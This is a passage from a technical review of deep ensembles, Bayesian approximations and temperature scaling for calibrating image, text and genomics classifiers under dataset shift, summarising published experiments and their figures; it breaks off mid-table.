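The text and genomics experiments in the same paper instead concern out-of-distribution inputs, which belong to none of the training classes. Ovadia and colleagues trained a network on ten of the topics in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts, and tested it on posts from the other ten, which they called "shifted". Only the ensemble had consistently more spread-out predictions on these posts. For genomics, they trained networks on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on DNA from those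 classes and sixty others. The ensemble did best again, but even its predictions with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

### Where the ensemble did not win

On MNIST, Ovadia and colleagues rotated the digits or slid them sideways by increasing amounts. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test digits, but under strong shift it had the best Brier score by a wide margin. It was generally less confident and made far fewer confident mistakes, which explains the better score.

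That success did not carry over to larger problems. The researchers could use variational inference on CIFAR-10 only after removing batch normalisation, a standard component of the ResNet, restricting the method to one layer in each block and tuning the starting values carefully. It then came second to the ensemble in Brier score at the upper quartile. They could not get it to work well on ImageNet or with the text network, and they warn that how methods rank on MNIST does not predict how they rank on other datasets.

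In the Criteo experiment, models predicted whether a user would click on an online advertisement. The data consisted of 37 million records, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. To create shift, the researchers replaced each categorical value with a random one at a fixed probability, then raised that probability. This roughly imitates how product or user codes appear and disappear over time.

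Here the ensemble was less well calibrated than the single network or dropout. Its median ECE was 0.100, compared with 0.097 for the single network and 0.085 for dropout, and its ECE was also marginally worse than the single network's at the other two quartiles. The ensemble did better than the single network on proper scores, with a median NLL of 0.552 against 0.788 and a median Brier score of 0.366 against 0.385. Once more than 60% of the categorical values were random, dropout overtook the ensemble in Brier score too.

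The Brier score can be split into reliability, which measures calibration, and resolution, which measures how far predictions for different cases usefully differ from the overall average. Part of the reason is that the ensemble's resolution fell faster than that of any other method. Its reliability stayed better than the others' over most of the range, although its ECE was middling. Two reasonable measures of calibration therefore give different rankings, so the Criteo result does not clearly show that ensembles are better calibrated under shift.

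### Ensemble size and network size

Ovadia and colleagues tested ensembles of different sizes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with increasing Gaussian blur. Scores kept improving up to 50 members on CIFAR-10, but five members gave most of the gain. This fits the $v/M$ term in the expected Brier score, which shrinks in proportion to $1/M$ at any strength of shift. The variance $v$ may grow under shift, in which case the $v/5$ left with five members would grow too.

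An ensemble of ten also has ten times the parameters of one network, so its advantage might come from size alone. To check, the researchers doubled the number of filters in the single network and in the dropout network on CIFAR-10. Neither became more accurate or better calibrated under medium to heavy corruption. This is evidence against the simplest version of the size explanation, but the control is limited. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples a convolutional network's parameters, which still leaves it with less than half as many as the ensemble, and the experiment covers only one architecture. Later researchers have compared ensembles with a much wider range of larger networks.

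On the image datasets, the ensemble outperformed dropout despite using less computation per prediction. It made ten network passes for each image, while dropout averaged the results of 128. The ensemble did need more computation for training and more storage.

### Why temperature scaling fails as the shift grows

A temperature fitted to clean data is fixed, so it cannot adjust when the confidence error changes with the shift. Suppose that on a typical clean image, a two-class network's logit for the predicted class is 3 units above the other, which gives a confidence of 95%. If only 88% of its answers are right, a temperature of 1.5 lowers the confidence to 88%.

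Now suppose that fog reduces the typical logit gap to 2 and accuracy to 60%. The uncorrected confidence is 88%, and the same temperature lowers it only to 79%. The network is still badly overconfident, with confidence exceeding accuracy by 19 points instead of 28. Calibrating it on foggy images would require a temperature of about 4.9, which would cut confidence on clean images to 65%. Temperature scaling also helps only partly on CIFAR-10, where it reduces the upper-quartile ECE from 0.288 to 0.180, still well above the ensemble's 0.110.

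How much temperature scaling helps under shift depends on how well the network was calibrated before the shift. If a network is well calibrated on clean data, the fitted temperature is close to 1 and has little effect under shift. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested temperature scaling on satellite images, using 16 pretrained networks with a simple classifier on top. Average ECE on clean images was below 0.04. Under simulated cloud of medium strength, the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it.

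If a network is underconfident on clean data, the fitted temperature is below 1 and raises confidence, which does harm once accuracy drops. That would explain the Criteo results, where temperature scaling raised the single network's median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113 and worsened both proper scores. In a January 2020 summary, Ovadia and colleagues wrote that temperature scaling "often made things worse on shifted data". Their published quartiles support this only for Criteo; on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it improved every quartile of all three scores.

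Fitting a single temperature to many kinds of corruption does not remove the problem either, because the correction has to change with the input. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, treated each corruption at each strength in ImageNet-C as a separate condition. A temperature fitted to one condition calibrated the network for that condition. When they fitted one temperature to pooled data from many conditions, a ResNet-50's average ECE within those conditions fell only from 7.4% to 5.8%, and that of another ResNet-50 with different pretraining did not fall at all. When they instead predicted a temperature for each image from the network's internal features, the first network's error fell to 3.8%.

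An ensemble's correction does change with the input, since averaging lowers confidence most where members disagree. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, measured this with four-member ensembles of ResNet-18 networks, following the 2019 protocol. From clean CIFAR-10 to the strongest corruptions, the ensemble's average disagreement, measured by the mutual-information term, rose from 0.037 to 0.176. The corresponding scores at the highest strength were:

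| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.558 | 2.545 | 0.323 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.578 | 2.054 | 0.251 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.575 | 1.682 | 0.206 |

Dropout matched the ensemble in accuracy, so the ensemble's better NLL and ECE come from its probabilities. But the extra disagreement was far from enough. On clean images the ensemble's ECE was 0.007, a fifth of the single network's 0.034; under the strongest corruption it was nearly two thirds. The absolute gap between the two methods had grown while the relative gap had shrunk, which is one reason why papers can describe similar results in very different tones. (BatchEnsemble, the cheaper method in the paper's title, performed much like a single network.)

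### Later repetitions

The 2019 experiments used convolutional networks that are small or old by present standards. Suteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, repeated the test with ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Their ensembles had four members, which all started from the same pretrained weights. The ECE at each strength, averaged over 15 corruption types and given in per cent, was:

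| Test data and method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, single network | 4.2 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| ImageNet-C, ensemble | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C, single network | 8.2 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 17.5 | 23.6 |
| CIFAR-100-C, ensemble | 5.4 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 17.1 |

The ensemble stayed almost perfectly calibrated on ImageNet-C even as its accuracy fell from 76% to 44%, but its calibration error tripled on CIFAR-100-C. At the highest corruption strength, averaging reduced overconfidence by a similar amount on both datasets, about 9 points on ImageNet-C and 7 on CIFAR-100-C. The single networks, however, had become overconfident to different degrees. It seems that averaging lowers confidence by a moderate amount, and that whether this is enough depends mostly on how overconfident the members are.

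Ensembles have done better than other approximations in most comparisons. For example, *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper on a new variant of the Laplace approximation, found that deep ensembles beat both that variant and Monte Carlo dropout at every corruption strength on CIFAR-100-C, with a wider lead at strength 5. Both of the other methods explore the weights around a single solution.

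There are counterexamples. With convolutional networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, Suteu and Şerban found that a deep ensemble's ECE rose from 5.6% to 16.7% across the five corruption strengths, while two ensembles whose members share most of their weights stayed below 9%. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports worse results with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. At strengths 1, 3 and 5, the deep ensemble's accuracy was 85%, 43% and 16%, and its ECE was 0.042, 0.276 and 0.266. Dropout was more accurate at strengths 3 and 5, and other methods had better NLL, ECE and Brier scores at strength 5.

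At strength 5, the ensemble's probabilities were worse than uniform guessing on both measures. The ensemble had an NLL of 4.01 and a Brier score of 1.05, while a model that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% scores 2.30 and 0.90. Ensembles are nevertheless the method most often recommended for such conditions.

The satellite study included a restricted form of ensemble, in which five classifiers with different seeds shared one frozen pretrained network. This helped somewhat under medium cloud. With one of the pretrained networks, however, it improved ECE by 0.026 at strength 3 but worsened it by 0.027 at strength 5. The classifiers all receive the same features, so they can hardly correct one another if cloud has ruined those features. The results of Lehmann and colleagues are therefore better evidence about ensembling the last layer than about ensembling whole networks.

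### What artificial corruptions can and cannot show

Corruption benchmarks keep the underlying photographs, labels and class frequencies the same, so any change in a score must come from the corruption. Increasing the corruption in steps shows where a method begins to fail, and researchers can test every method on exactly the same images.

For the same reason, the benchmarks cover only shifts in which the inputs change and the labels stay the same. They contain no label shift or concept shift. They also leave misleading associations in place, since blurring a photo of a camel on sand, for example, does not remove the sand.

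Strength levels are not comparable across corruption types. Fog at strength 3 typically hides more of an object than a brightness change at the same strength. Hendrycks and Dietterich compensated by dividing the errors for each corruption type by those of an older network, AlexNet, before averaging. Comparisons of ensembles generally use raw scores, so the hardest corruptions have the most influence on the upper quartiles. The mix of corruptions is also arbitrary. Four of the 15 main types are blurs, and images from a particular camera may have none of them.

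At the highest strengths, it may be impossible to recover the label from the image. In the satellite study, the strongest simulated cloud covers the whole image. No model can be accurate on such images, so the test measures only whether confidence falls to match. This is useful to know, but it is a different skill from recognising slightly blurred objects.

Newer networks may have seen corruptions like those in ImageNet-C during training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, and easily found pictures with the same sorts of noise, blur, weather and compression. For a network trained on such a collection, these corruptions are hardly a shift, and its good scores may reflect familiarity. Li and colleagues also found that recent models' scores on ImageNet-C had begun to level off, while their own six more artificial distortions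 still separated the models clearly. The 2019 image results do not have this problem, because those networks were trained only on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

A ranking obtained on artificially corrupted data may not hold for new hospitals, cameras or places, so it has to be tested there separately. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) started from this concern in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* and found that ensembling still improved calibration across eight tasks with realistic shifts.

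## Experiments comparing ensembles with Bayesian methods

In the 2019 corruption tests, an ensemble made by repeating ordinary training outperformed dropout and variational inference, two methods meant to approximate a Bayesian posterior. Researchers have found evidence for two possible explanations. One is that these methods approximate the posterior badly, so a closer approximation would perform as well as the ensemble. The other is that the posterior itself predicts poorly on shifted data, so a closer approximation would do worse.

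### Independent runs and samples around one solution

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested the idea that most Bayesian approximations explore the neighbourhood of one solution, while separately trained networks reach different ones. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and compared them in pairs. For the weights they used cosine similarity,

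$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1^\top w_2}{\|w_1\|\,\|w_2\|},$$

which is 1 when two weight vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For the predictions, they counted the share of test images to which the two networks gave different labels.

Networks saved at different moments of one training run had similar weights and predicted similar labels. Networks from different seeds had almost perpendicular weights and disagreed on many more labels. The disagreement on labels is stronger evidence that the networks learned different functions than the difference in weights, because reordering a network's hidden units, together with their connections, changes the weights without changing any prediction.

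The researchers then generated variants of a single trained network by moving its weights in random directions, switching off random units, and sampling from two Gaussians fitted to the weights from the last steps of training. One Gaussian treated each weight separately, and the other followed the main directions in which the weights had moved. These variants represent dropout, SWAG and similar methods.

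Inaccurate networks disagree more simply because they make more mistakes, so Fort and colleagues divided disagreement by the variant's error rate. They also worked out how much two networks would disagree if their errors were unrelated. With accuracies $a$ and $a^*$ and $C$ classes, that share is

$$a^*(1-a) + a(1-a^*) + (1-a)(1-a^*)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}.$$

Two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes would disagree on 18.9% of images if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes. Independent runs fell short of this limit, but at a given accuracy they disagreed more than the variants did. The variants gained diversity mainly by losing accuracy. The gap was wider on harder datasets and with stronger networks.

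The gap in diversity between independent runs and the other methods also widened under shift. Fort and colleagues drew five networks by each method and measured how far their predictions diverged from the average. On out-of-distribution images of house numbers, the divergence was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.155 for random directions, 0.153 for networks saved during one run, and 0.087 and 0.034 for the two Gaussians. Averaging near-identical predictions hardly lowers confidence, so the greater diversity of independent runs could explain why ensembles did better in the 2019 tests. The evidence is indirect, though, because the methods also differ in other ways.

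One Bayesian sampler repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate to visit several solutions in one run, but it still found less diverse solutions than separate runs did. Combining an ensemble with sampling around each member worked better than either approach alone. It improved accuracy and Brier score on clean and corrupted images, although most of the benefit came from the independent runs.

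### Whether an ensemble is Bayesian

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that ensembles approximate Bayesian inference rather than compete with it. In their view, averaging over weight settings instead of choosing one is the defining feature of a Bayesian method. Ordinary training replaces the posterior with a single point, and an ensemble replaces it with several points in different regions. Even if these points are not faithful samples from the posterior, they can approximate the Bayesian average better than a thousand samples from one region, which may all predict nearly the same thing.

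Their method MultiSWAG extends this idea. It runs SWAG, which Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, from $K$ random starts and mixes the resulting Gaussians. In the notation of *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), the approximate posterior is

$$q(w \mid \mathcal D) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal N(w;\, \hat w_k, \hat\Sigma_k).$$

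Wilson and Izmailov report that their method predicts better than a deep ensemble for a similar training time. Fort and colleagues also found an improvement when they sampled around each ensemble member.

One objection to calling a plain ensemble Bayesian is that training searches for the best-fitting weights, and nothing in it makes the members spread out as samples from a posterior would. In *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) cite Wild and colleagues (2024), who concluded that ensembles are not Bayesian unless their members train jointly with an added term that rewards diversity. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also consider Wilson and Izmailov's argument approximate and not rigorous.

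Both of those analyses fix the prior in advance. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues instead let the data choose it, an approach called empirical Bayes. They pick the prior $\pi$ that gives the training data the highest average likelihood, $\mathbb E_{w\sim\pi}[p(\mathcal D\mid w)]$. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the best prior puts all its mass on weights that reach the maximum likelihood $c$. Bayes' rule then changes nothing:

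$$\pi(w \mid \mathcal D) \;\propto\; \pi(w)\,p(\mathcal D\mid w) \;=\; c\,\pi(w).$$

If every member reaches that maximum, an ensemble is both an optimal prior of this kind and the posterior under that prior, so its unweighted average is an exact Bayesian average.

The proof is correct, but it explains little about performance. It applies equally to a single network at the maximum, so it gives no reason to prefer five networks to one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that it does not identify which of the many optimal priors gives the best uncertainty estimates, and that such priors could be called too strong because they make Bayesian inference trivial. The result also requires the members' likelihoods to be exactly equal. If two members' average training losses differ by 0.001 on 50,000 images, their log-likelihoods differ by 50, and Bayes' rule would give one over $10^{21}$ times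 the weight of the other.

### A much closer approximation

Researchers can measure how closely an ensemble's predictions match a Bayesian average. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) produced the reference for this comparison by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a 20-layer ResNet, using 512 TPU chips. Each sample took 70,248 steps, each requiring a pass through all 40,960 training images. They ran three independent chains of samples and kept 240 samples from each. The whole run took over 60 million passes through the data, compared with 25,000 for an ensemble of 50 networks.

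They trained every method without data augmentation, the random changes engineers normally make to training images, because augmentation does not fit neatly into the Bayesian formula. The ordinary networks were therefore weaker than usual. A single one reached 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a similar network trained with augmentation reached 90% in experiments by Fort and colleagues.

The table shows each method's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and its average accuracy over all corruptions and strengths in CIFAR-10-C. It also shows how often each method chose the same class as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. All figures are percentages. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics is a sampler that needs less computation than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It adds noise to ordinary training steps and averages the networks it passes through.

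| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Same class, clean | Same class, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6 | 70.9 | 94.0 | 86.0 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 77.0 | 91.5 | 79.3 |
| Langevin dynamics | 89.3 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 78.0 |
| Variational inference | 86.5 | 75.4 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Single network | 83.4 | 71.0 | 85.5 | 72.0 |

(The agreement figures in the first row compare one chain with the other two.)

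Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was about one percentage point more accurate than the ensemble on clean images but six points less accurate on corrupted ones. At high corruption strengths, even a single ordinary network did better than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also had poor log-likelihood under most corruptions, while its calibration error was sometimes lower and sometimes higher than that of the other methods. Langevin dynamics was nearly two points more accurate than the ensemble on corrupted images.

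On clean images, the ensemble matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo more often than variational inference did, which supports Wilson and Izmailov's view that ensembles approximate Bayesian inference. But on corrupted images, the ensemble did better than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo by departing from its predictions, which that view cannot explain. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the gains of Bayesian methods on corrupted data may be a sign of poor approximation.

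Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the reference method, was slightly better than the ensemble at recognising out-of-distribution inputs. Izmailov and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image received higher confidence than a randomly chosen image from another dataset. Against CIFAR-100, this happened 85.7% of the time for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 85.3% for the ensemble; against images of house numbers, the rates were 88.1% and 85.3%. However, the same posterior can make classification of familiar objects in noisy photographs worse.

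Part of the problem is that individual Monte Carlo samples fit the training data less closely than trained networks do. Averaging the samples more than makes up for this on clean images, but not on noisy ones. On MNIST digits with heavy Gaussian noise, an ordinary network was right nearly 60% of the time and a single sample only about 20%.

### The pixel that is always zero

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced much of this failure to weights that the training data leave undetermined. Their simplest example is a pixel near the edge of an MNIST image that is black, with value zero, in every training image. Hidden unit $j$ in the first layer computes

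$$z_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big),$$

where $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $w_{ij}$ its weight, $b_j$ a constant and $\phi$ a fixed nonlinear function. If $x_i$ is always zero, $w_{ij}$ never affects a training prediction, so the data carry no information about it. Under the usual independent priors, its posterior is exactly its prior, and each posterior sample contains a fresh random value.

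This does no harm until noise makes the pixel nonzero. Suppose the prior standard deviation is 0.1, as in the MNIST experiments, and noise sets 100 such pixels to 1. Each hidden unit then receives an additional random input with standard deviation $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1^2} = 1$. Averaging the predictions would cancel these random inputs in a linear model, but not in a neural network, where they pass through further nonlinear layers.

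The same happens with any linear combination of inputs that stays constant in training. If two neighbouring pixels always have equal values, the training data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. When noise makes the pixels unequal, that difference affects the predictions. In convolutional networks, the combinations that matter are those within the small patches that each filter covers.

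This explains why some corruptions do far more harm than others. Noise breaks such regularities, while moving a digit sideways leaves the patches mostly unchanged, and the Bayesian networks performed well on digits moved this way. Izmailov and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly by adding noise to MNIST images along chosen directions. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least badly hurt the Bayesian average but barely affected an ordinary network. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

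Ordinary training avoids the problem because it leaves unused weights small. The gradient of such a weight from the data is zero, so only weight decay, a penalty on large weights, changes it, shrinking it towards zero. Without weight decay, it stays at its initial value, which is normally small. On MNIST, removing the penalty made little difference to robustness, but starting from larger weights made the networks worse under most corruptions. Ensemble members are ordinary networks, so the same explanation applies to them.

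On this account, part of the ensemble's advantage comes from expressing *less* uncertainty than the posterior. All its members nearly ignore the unused pixel, although no training image showed that it was irrelevant. This helps if the pixel later contains noise but hurts if it contains information.

Variational inference happens to be less harmed by the shift than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, because it models the weights as independent Gaussians, which cannot easily represent uncertainty about one particular combination of weights. On noisy MNIST digits, a fully connected network reached 62.5% accuracy with variational inference, compared with 43.2% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 70.6% for a single ordinary network.

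### Priors that help

If the posterior copies the prior wherever the data are silent, one remedy is a better prior. Izmailov and colleagues proposed one called EmpCov for the weights of the first layer:

$$p(w) = \mathcal N(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Along a direction in which the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so the weights stay near zero there. With this prior, Bayesian networks became competitive with deep ensembles on CIFAR-10-C. For a convolutional network on MNIST, accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 32.7% to 58.3%.

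EmpCov helped little with the fog and brightness corruptions on MNIST, which raise the average pixel value. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel shifts a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of the filter's weights. A second prior, SumFilter, therefore pulls that sum towards zero. It greatly improved accuracy under fog and brightness, but not under Gaussian noise. Priors that only allow more large weights, such as the Laplace and Student-t distributions, did not solve the problem.

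Neither remedy works in every case. With EmpCov, the Bayesian network still did worse than a single ordinary network when contrast changed on CIFAR-10. EmpCov also gave no protection against a misleading shortcut in an experiment where ten pixels revealed the correct digit in training but not in testing. With a convolutional network, accuracy was 48.6% for a single network, 73.0% for an ensemble of ten, and about 64% for Bayesian networks with either a Gaussian prior or EmpCov. The ensemble's gain of 24 points suggests that different seeds led its members to rely on the shortcut in different ways. With a fully connected network, however, the ensemble gained nothing, and the Bayesian network with a Gaussian prior was best.

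### Whether the samples represent the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is exact only in the limit of unlimited running time, so the reference it provides may be inaccurate. For the ResNet, Izmailov and colleagues checked this with the statistic $\hat R$, which compares the variation across all chains with the variation within each one. A value near 1 means the chains agree. On clean CIFAR-10 images, about 91% of the predicted probabilities had an $\hat R$ below 1.1. Some individual weights had a very large $\hat R$, which shows that the chains had not fully explored the space of weights. The researchers found no evidence of a problem in the predictions, which matter more than the individual weights.

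*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the published samples and found that accuracy differed by up to 8% between chains on some image corruptions, far more than it varied within a chain. One chain was less robust than the other two on every corruption examined. This suggests that the chains were sampling different regions of the posterior, so longer runs or more chains might change the results. Gillis and Trappenberg nevertheless describe these runs as a "gold-standard reference posterior".

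The six-point deficit on CIFAR-10-C is therefore less certain than it appears from the small error bars. The largest individual gaps are harder to dismiss. Under the strongest pixelation, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached 44% accuracy and a single ordinary network reached 69%. The argument about the black pixel is a proof about the exact posterior, so it does not depend on the sampler. It does depend on the prior and on the corruption affecting inputs that never varied in training.

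## Experiments on what makes members differ, from seeds to architectures

Networks trained from different seeds disagree more than samples drawn around one solution, but they still share a dataset, an architecture and a set of hyperparameters, which are choices such as the learning rate that an engineer makes before training. Researchers have tried varying each of these to make the members' errors less alike. The risk is that the members also get worse. For NLL, the trade-off is exact:

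$$\text{NLL}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{NLL}(p_m) - G .$$

Here $G$ is the gain from averaging that Jensen's inequality guarantees. A change to the members helps only if it raises $G$ by more than it raises their mean NLL.

### Resampled data

Changing only the seed doesn't make individual members worse, because each one trains on all the data with the best known settings. However, the members' disagreement then doesn't show how predictions would change with a different training sample. Bootstrap resampling, the basis of bagging, adds that variation and works well for decision trees, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it hurt neural networks and attributed this to the examples each resample leaves out.

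In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) tested whether bootstrapping hurts ensembles because each member trains on fewer distinct examples. Even after they adjusted for the share of distinct examples, bootstrap ensembles did no better than simpler baselines, so lost data is not the whole explanation. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) reports similar damage in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. Resampling gave each member less experience to learn from, made its training batches smaller and increased disagreement between members, and the experiment could not separate these causes.

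Medical imaging often uses a milder form of resampling. nnU-Net, a standard program for marking organs and lesions in scans, splits the data into five folds and trains five networks, each on four of the folds. This cross-validation is meant to estimate accuracy, but the five networks also make a convenient ensemble. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of uncertainty in medical segmentation. Ten reported using deep ensembles, but seven of those had used cross-validation networks.

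They then compared five fold networks with five networks trained on all the data from different seeds, keeping the architecture and training schedule the same. The two ensembles marked the images about equally well. The seed ensemble was better calibrated on all three datasets. Its average calibration error, a measure related to ECE, was 16.7% against the fold ensemble's 19.3% on MRI scans, 18.3% against 19.6% on CT scans and 17.9% against 19.9% on retinal photographs. The fold ensemble's uncertainty matched disagreement among human annotators slightly better on the CT and retinal images.

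To test shifted data, the researchers held out one MRI site, one eye centre and the CT scans in which disease had altered the organs' outlines. They concluded that neither ensemble was consistently better, but their calibration results slightly favour the seed ensemble. It did better on both calibration measures in all three datasets, and four of the six confidence intervals for the differences excluded zero. However, the MRI site had only four patients, and on the retinal photographs the seed ensemble was, if anything, worse at flagging failed cases.

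Each fold network also had a fifth less training data, so the fold ensemble's poorer calibration could have come from weaker members or from differences in their training data, and the study cannot separate the two. Its results are still enough to decide whether to reuse the fold networks or train five more.

### Hyperparameters

Members with different hyperparameters can all train on the full dataset, but some must use settings that are not the best. In *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020) proposed hyper-deep ensembles, a procedure for finding settings that work well together.

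The procedure begins with a random search that trains, say, 100 networks with random strengths of weight decay and label smoothing (training on slightly softened labels). Greedy selection then starts with the network that has the lowest NLL on validation data and keeps adding whichever network most reduces the ensemble's NLL. The same network can be added more than once, which gives it more weight. Each selected configuration is then retrained from several seeds, and greedy selection runs again on this larger set, which can produce an ordinary seed ensemble.

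Varying the hyperparameters of four ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-100 raised ensemble accuracy from 72.6% for a seed ensemble to 74.2%, and lowered NLL from 0.971 to 0.925 and ECE from 0.059 to 0.049. With a Wide ResNet, a much larger network, NLL on CIFAR-100 fell only from 0.661 to 0.652. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 accuracy rose only from 93.7% to 94.0%, and ECE got slightly worse. All the ensemble methods had similar mean accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, so there is little sign that varied hyperparameters made the ensemble more robust.

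The repeated seeds mattered little. Wenzel and colleagues compared two versions of the procedure, each with a budget of 70 small networks. The version that used all 70 for random search did almost as well as the one that kept some for repeated seeds. With three small convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, for example, accuracy was 45.1% without repeated seeds and 45.2% with them.

### Architectures

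Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, varied the architecture and kept the training routine fixed. Their networks consist of repeated cells, small graphs in which each connection performs an operation such as a convolution. Changing the operations and connections gives about $10^{18}$ possible architectures. The researchers proposed two algorithms that each train a pool of networks and then greedily pick ensemble members from it, without repeats.

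The random-search algorithm fills the pool with randomly drawn architectures. The evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of 50 random architectures. At each step it finds the ten networks that would make the best ensemble, picks one of them at random, changes an operation or connection in a copy, and trains the copy. The new network joins the population and the oldest one leaves. Because the algorithm copies networks that are useful in an ensemble, it can choose one with unusual strengths over one that is better on its own. The final ensemble is selected from every network trained during the search.

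The researchers selected members for shift using validation images with four types of corruption, then tested the ensembles on 15 other types at the same strength. No network trained on corrupted images. The table gives the percentage error rates of ten-member ensembles. The seed figures are for the best of three fixed architectures in each condition.

| Dataset | Clean, seeds | Clean, evolved | Strength 5, seeds | Strength 5, evolved |
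|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 41.1 | 37.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.9 | 30.4 | 64.3 | 61.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 37.5 | 37.0 | 70.5 | 70.2 |

Random search did nearly as well as evolution. On the two CIFAR datasets, the advantage was small on clean images and larger under strong corruption. But on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it never exceeded half a point. ECE on CIFAR-10 fell by up to 40%.

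In these experiments, greater disagreement could make up for weaker members. On clean CIFAR-10, the members selected by random search had a mean NLL of 0.485, compared with 0.438 for the members of one of the seed ensembles, but the mixed ensemble still had a lower NLL than the seed ensemble.

A smaller experiment compared several sources of variety under the same corruptions. The error rates are again in per cent, for ten members:

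| What varies | CIFAR-10, clean | Strength 3 | Strength 5 | CIFAR-100, clean | Strength 3 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 8.2 | 25.9 | 43.3 | 28.8 | 54.0 | 68.4 |
| Learning rate and weight decay | 8.1 | 25.0 | 40.8 | 28.1 | 52.7 | 67.2 |
| Depth and width | 8.0 | 24.1 | 42.1 | 28.8 | 53.1 | 67.9 |
| Cells, random search | 8.0 | 22.5 | 38.1 | 28.4 | 48.9 | 61.3 |
| Cells, evolution | 7.7 | 21.5 | 34.9 | 28.4 | 48.5 | 60.7 |

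Under corruption, varying the cells helped far more than varying the depth, width or training settings. The members of every ensemble except the seed ensemble were selected using corrupted validation images. This selection could account for the small gains in the second and third rows, but it is less likely to explain the larger gains from different cells.

*Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) compared a seed ensemble with one whose members keep different attention heads (parallel units in a transformer that relate parts of the input to one another) after pruning. The two were almost equally accurate under shift. Averaged over the five strengths of ImageNet-C, the pruned ensemble reached 56.5% accuracy and the seed ensemble 57.1%. At strength 5, the pruned ensemble was slightly ahead, with 36.8% against 36.0%.

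### Training methods and datasets

The most dissimilar networks differ in their training data and training objective. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, paired an ordinary ResNet-50 with dozens of other networks. To keep member quality nearly constant, they limited the main comparison to networks with 74% to 78% ImageNet accuracy. They adjusted each network's temperature and then averaged the logits. They measured how much the errors differed by the share of images that exactly one of the two networks classified correctly.

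The table gives some of their pairs, with all figures in per cent. SimCLR first learns, without labels, to recognise altered copies of the same image. CLIP and ALIGN learn to match images with their captions, using large collections from the web.

| Partner of the ResNet-50 | Main difference | Partner's accuracy | Exactly one right | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Seed | 76.2 | 8.5 | 77.3 |
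| ResNet-50 with 0.7 dropout | Hyperparameter | 74.5 | 10.6 | 76.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture | 74.6 | 14.7 | 78.9 |
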